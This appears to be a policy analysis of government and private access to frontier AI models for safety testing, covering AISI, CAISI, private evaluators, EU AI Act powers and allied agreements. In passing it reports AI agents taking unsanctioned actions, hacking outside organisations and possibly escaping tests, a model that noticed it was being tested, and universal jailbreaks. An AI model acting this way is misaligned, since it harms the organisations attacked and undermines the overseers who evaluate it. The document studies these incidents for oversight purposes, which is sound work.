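The government argues that cooperating with developers gets problems fixed. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models were widely used. The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. This is a reasonable argument for telling developers first, because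 publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

A harder problem is that the institute needs to keep its voluntary access. If it embarrasses a developer, it could lose access to the next model, so it has a reason to be gentle. AISI's record is mostly reassuring. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual cyber safeguards after AISI's unflattering September report on Astra. In August, AISI had attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its own incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic then withheld its next Mythos model from AISI and every other foreign organisation, but AISI tested the one after that.

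AISI also disclosed a serious failure of its own in that incident, which an institute concerned only with its reputation might have tried to hide. But outsiders see only the reports AISI publishes, so they would have little way to tell if it had softened a conclusion or dropped an awkward study to keep a developer's goodwill.

### Private evaluators and auditors

Private organisations could supply some of the independence that government testers lack. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

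| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find faults and improve alignment |

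Depending on the evaluation, the four private evaluators can see saved versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. In some respects this access is deeper than AISI's, because AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their best models. The private evaluators may therefore be better placed than either government to investigate why a model misbehaves.

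However, they are less independent of OpenAI. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and only two with fast access to a version whose chain of thought it could read. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

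If developers hire the same private evaluator, their tests are also not independent, and one error by that firm can affect all of them. ITPro has linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at a single testing firm, Irregular.

#### The auditors due under the White House Accord

OpenAI said its agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on self-policing that leading AI companies signed in September. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. Each company agreed to set up a safety-monitoring team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent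 committee of each board review compliance by then.

An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. It may also find little agreement on how to test. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for checking how safely AI agents act in the real world. The administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

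Each company will hire its own auditor, so the auditor will have an incentive to keep the company as a client. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but the law sets their duties. The published commitments do not require an AI auditor to test a model before release, replicate another tester's findings or publish its own. An auditor could still usefully check that a company follows its own rules, which neither AISI nor CAISI can insist on seeing.

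### What classified testers can do that private ones cannot

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing becomes less clear if developers hire their own evaluators. Private organisations already do much of the technical work. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit, a version of Astra with its refusals on biology removed, and Irregular used Astra to find unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

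A government tester can use classified information. If a model gives detailed advice on building a weapon, a private evaluator can judge whether the advice sounds plausible, but the information needed to know whether it would work may be classified. CAISI can ask experts from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to check the advice against that information. Officials can also know which hacking methods hostile states already have, and so whether a new method from a model adds to the danger. Private evaluators have no access to the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 unless the government grants it.

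Governments can also act on what they learn. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped AISI review the security of the Zero Energy network. When AISI published its results, the NCSC advised British organisations to reassess their resilience, take legacy systems offline, and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's deputy technology chief added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. A private evaluator can publish the same warning, but without the NCSC's authority or its knowledge of the networks at risk.

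These strengths make mistakes harder to catch, because few people can check classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it, without outside validation. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision.

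These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. They don't depend on developers for money, so they would be more independent of them than a company's auditor. They could repeat the NSA's tests without exposing its secrets, though this would add some time before release. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would be paying them, so they would be less independent of the American government than AISI.

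## What governments without first access can do

A government that neither hosts the leading developers nor gets to test their models first can pass laws that demand access, work with other governments, test whatever is publicly available, or negotiate an order of testing. One way to judge these options is by whether they would have prevented the dispute of September 2026, when AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release and the White House reportedly wanted American tests to come first.

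### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union has relied on law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check that a developer is meeting its duties |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | If the information under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
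| 93 | Require a developer to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine a developer | If the developer breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access, intentionally or through negligence |

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the "systemic risks". These risks therefore cover most of what AISI and CAISI test for.

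The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials request access to a model through an API (the interface software uses to send it prompts) or by other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added more detailed rules in July. They cover access and testing conditions that AISI has to negotiate for. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights, the machines that host it and any access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, and can tell the developer to switch off logging so it can't watch what the evaluators are trying.

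A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, but *Article 101* lists refusal among the breaches that carry the 3% maximum. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

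#### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

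One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Developers of general-purpose models probably can't decline to answer, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information", because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Mondaq explains that companies can decline to answer a "simple" request about certain other AI products.

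The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in August but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the summer's incidents in which the two companies' agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had reportedly judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, it will have grounds to evaluate the models itself. None of these accounts reports that an evaluation has begun.

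Enforcement could be slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Before fining an AI developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence of a breach.

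The AI Office also needs more people. It was adding 38 staff in the summer, according to AP. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Outside experts are scarce as well. When the Commission appoints one, it must consider whether that expert has had a contract with any developer in the past year. METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with OpenAI in November and would have to declare those agreements.

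A large fine would also cause political problems. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

#### Models that are not yet on sale in Europe

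Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, quoted in a legal analysis by Apollo Research, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists work before release as an exemption. The Act thus gives little support to the claim in Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission can now evaluate models before release.

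Despite the exemption, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. European officials can therefore learn that a model is coming even if they can't test it.

Internal use is a harder case. A developer's staff may work with a model for months before customers can buy it. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company, but finds it unclear how the Act treats general-purpose models used only internally. An explanatory recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping". The developer could find it harder to rely on that exclusion if staff also use the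 model for the company's ordinary business.

The summer's incidents may force an answer to whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. The exemption for work before release would be a weak defence for Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, but a better one for a model that OpenAI had never sold.

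#### If a developer withholds the model, or US law forbids access

A developer can put a model largely beyond the Act's reach by not selling it in Europe. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, but Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, became generally available the same day. IAPP notes that a general-purpose model is legally distinct from the systems that contain it. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could argue that the underlying model was on the European market and demand a version without safeguards. That argument would not have worked before 1 September because neither product was on sale yet.

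If American law barred a developer from giving European officials access to a model it already sold in Europe, the developer would have to break either American or European law, unless it could get an American licence. Under an export-control order like the June directive, giving access without a licence could lead to criminal penalties. The European penalty would be a fine, and the developer could limit its liability by withdrawing the model from Europe. It would probably obey American law, and Europe would then lose both the model and the chance to inspect it.

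European law is more useful when the American request is informal, as the one reported in September was, because only the European demand would be legally binding. A developer could tell American officials that it had no choice but to comply with it.

It would not have helped AISI, however, because Britain is outside the EU. If Parliament had copied the Act, AISI could have gained access to the model behind Fable 5.1 soon after its release. For AISI to gain access earlier, Parliament would also have had to drop the Act's exemption for unreleased models. Even a law requiring tests before any sale in Britain might not have covered a launch limited to American organisations.

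Legal powers can also make voluntary access harder to get. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, while AISI had already tested the model. AISI's expertise and its lack of legal powers may both explain the difference. However, OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

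The EU may have more influence over early testing through its code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", though RUSI complains that the code does not define the phrase. After a release, the AI Office can ask what outside testing a developer allowed beforehand, and its August requests covered external evaluation. This gives developers a reason to let outside evaluators in early, but those evaluators could all be American companies.

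### Agreements that share methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Its members are developing common approaches to evaluation and documentation, according to Christoph. In a joint international exercise in July 2025, participants worked on methods for testing whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cyber threats, according to AISI. The network continued its work on best practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

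Britain also has agreements with individual countries. Under its agreement with Australia, announced on 25 May 2026, the two institutes work together on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. Its joint statement with Germany, dated 30 June, covers working together to develop advanced AI safely and to understand and manage its risks.

AISI does not mention access to unreleased models when it describes the network or these two agreements. The omission may be significant, because AISI did mention sharing "model access" when it announced its partnership with the United States in 2024. But even an explicit promise by Germany or Australia to share access would be of little use unless that country had access itself and the developers allowed it to share.

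The agreements could make late access more useful, though they would not have prevented the September dispute. A tester who receives a model on release day can start with tests that another institute has already checked for mistakes, and results from different countries are easier to compare if everyone counts success the same way.

Institutes can also send their tests to someone who already has the model. AISI has published many of its tools, including Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did. In September an American organisation with Mythos 5.1 could in principle have run British tests and sent back the records, if Anthropic had allowed it. But AISI would have had to rely on someone else to elicit the model's capabilities, and to reveal any private tests it wanted run. Developers could then train later models on those tests,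 deliberately or by accident.

### Reactions in South Korea and Australia

The June directive unsettled other countries' testers well before the September dispute. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

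This modest demand was for warning rather than a veto. Warning would have given AISI time to object to the September request or look for another way to test the model, but would not by itself have given it access. About two months after the Seoul meeting, the United States, which belongs to the international network, reportedly made a request that affected another member.

The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) presented itself as the view of "Australian experts, researchers, technologists and citizens". Its only signatory was Alistair Quinn, a psychiatry registrar with a degree in computational biology, so it is not evidence of what Australian AI experts thought. Its arguments still deserve attention because they set out the allied case in some detail.

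The letter accepts that the United States may keep powerful models from its adversaries, but objects to treating allies the same way. On 31 March 2026, Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic that provided for joint safety evaluations with Australia's institute. Ten weeks later, the American directive cut off access to the newest models. An agreement with a developer can promise more than one with another government, but neither protects against a binding American order.

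Quinn also warned in the letter that cutting off allies would push them towards Chinese models. RUSI makes a similar argument and points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This seems a reasonable concern for a government choosing which models its hospitals or ministries will use, but it matters less for a tester, who can't learn what an American model can do by testing a Chinese one.

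The letter asked for an exemption for allies, a short timetable for restoring access, Australian participation in testing the suspended models, and consultation before any future export-control action that affected allies. The exemption would cover members of Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries) and AUKUS (a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States), and Britain belongs to both. An exemption that covered informal requests and restricted launches as well as export controls would have prevented the September dispute, but the letter's version applied only to the June directive. The consultation requirement would not have applied to an informal request either, because it covered only export-control actions.

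### Tests that need no permission

Anyone can test an open-weight model. Such tests are useful because criminals and hostile states can use the same model and remove its safeguards. A government can also use them to measure how far open models lag behind the closed models it has seen, as was done with Kimi K3 in July.

That gap has been shrinking. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in its July 2026 study. If the latest estimate held, an open-weight model with cyber skills like those of Mythos 5.1 would appear between January and April 2027. A government that waited to test such a model would learn something useful about the danger, but only when attackers had the model too.

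Governments can study some questions with models that are already on sale, provided that the models' safeguards don't interfere. One such question is whether leading coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information, which AISI tested in October. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it appears to.

After a closed model is released, a government can buy access like any other customer, though with the safeguards on. This works only as long as the developer keeps serving foreign customers. In June, foreign governments lost access to Fable 5 three days after its launch.

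Governments can also try to depend less on American developers. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, plans what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. A capable British model would give Britain an alternative for its own services and perhaps more influence in negotiations, but AISI could not have used it to learn what Mythos 5.1 could do.

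Better defences would reduce the harm from learning about a new model late. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government planned to make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches and to use frontier AI to protect its own departments. These measures are worthwhile whichever government tests first, because no tester finds every danger.

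### Britain's plan for common principles

Britain's most ambitious proposal is to broker common rules for frontier AI that would apply worldwide. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the offer at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to LBC. He said it would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of leading economies.

Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to LBC. Butcher reports that Trump wants American developers largely to police themselves, and the White House Accord in September followed that approach. The G20, which includes the United States, cannot bind its members, so Britain has no obvious way to secure strong rules if the United States opposes them.

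Burnham's proposal would not have prevented the September dispute even if it had come earlier, because principles for developing AI need not specify which government tests a model first. Britain could ask for a clause on access, but a vague promise to cooperate with foreign testers would still allow a 30-day wait. A clause that ruled out waiting would contradict the policy that a senior American official defended in September.

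An agreement limited to testing might be easier to reach. Trump objects to restraints on American companies, and letting an ally's institute test alongside American officials would not restrict what those companies can build or sell. The reported withdrawal of the request in October suggests that Washington is more flexible about British testing than about international regulation.

### Proposals for an agreed order of testing

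The published proposals mostly deal with who should have access and on what terms. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria, based on an organisation's function, for the trusted partners that can receive covered frontier models early under Executive Order 14409. AISI would then learn whether it could qualify. It might not, because the federation describes trusted partners as critical infrastructure firms.

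RUSI calls for shared standards on who gets access, how and when. Such standards could have prevented the dispute if developers had agreed to give certain government testers every new frontier model before releasing it to anyone else. A standard limited to public releases would not have covered Mythos 5.1.

Neither proposal says which government should test first. An agreement between Britain and the United States could settle that in several ways.

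| Arrangement | How it would work | Would it have prevented the September dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous access | Both governments receive the model on the same day | Yes, if it covered models released only in the United States |
| Fixed window | American officials test first for an agreed number of days, then AISI receives the model automatically | Yes, if the window ended early enough before release |
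| Shared secure facility | British testers use the model on computers in an approved American or jointly run site | Only if Washington's objection was to the model leaving secure American premises |
| Mutual acceptance | Each government accepts the other's results and does not repeat the tests | It would have made AISI's lack of access matter less, if Washington shared its results |

#### Simultaneous access and fixed windows

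Simultaneous access would give AISI the most time, and the two institutes have worked this way before. But it would require the United States to give up the first access that the senior official called American policy. The two governments would probably also have to agree on when to disclose flaws.

The two governments could extend De Mooy's idea of a maximum review period to foreign testers. The United States would keep some priority, but once the period ended, the developer could give AISI the model without asking permission.

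Developers are more likely to accept a short American window than a long one. If the US government had ten days and AISI then needed four weeks, the developer would have to finish the model 38 days before release. With a 30-day American window, it would have to finish 58 days before release. The US government might need to run only its most urgent tests in the first ten days, because it could continue testing while AISI worked.

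Some evidence suggests that American officials think in terms of weeks. According to the Australian letter, an administration official told Axios in June that Anthropic's models would stay locked down until America's national security apparatus was "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. But if the United States wants priority so that it can finish repairing its own systems, officials may resist any deadline or ask for frequent extensions.

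The agreement would also have to define "release". If the deadline for British access were counted back from public release, a developer could give the model to selected American companies months before AISI saw it. To cover the case of Mythos 5.1, the deadline would have to fall before the first release to *any* outside customer.

#### Shared facilities and mutual acceptance

A shared facility would address some of the security concerns that AISI's August incident raised. British staff could run their tests without taking the model's weights to London, and American officials could inspect the security arrangements. A developer's own offices might not be safe enough. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

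Even if they worked in the United States, British testers might need a licence under the rule on deemed exports if Washington issued another order like June's. They would also need some privacy from their hosts, or they might avoid tests that they did not want the Americans or the developer to see. The EU's rules address a similar problem by letting the Commission stop a developer from logging what the Commission's evaluators do.

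Mutual acceptance of test results would spare two governments from running the same tests. But AISI cannot accept findings it has not seen, CAISI has become less open about new American models, and the NSA's reviews are classified. The US government would have to share detailed results, including how long the tests ran and which safeguards were on, before Britain could reasonably rely on them.

Even with full disclosure, Britain would lose the chance to catch what the Americans missed. Mutual acceptance therefore makes most sense for routine tests with settled methods, such as standard sets of hacking tasks. AISI could then use a short period of access to test for dangers that the American tests did not cover.
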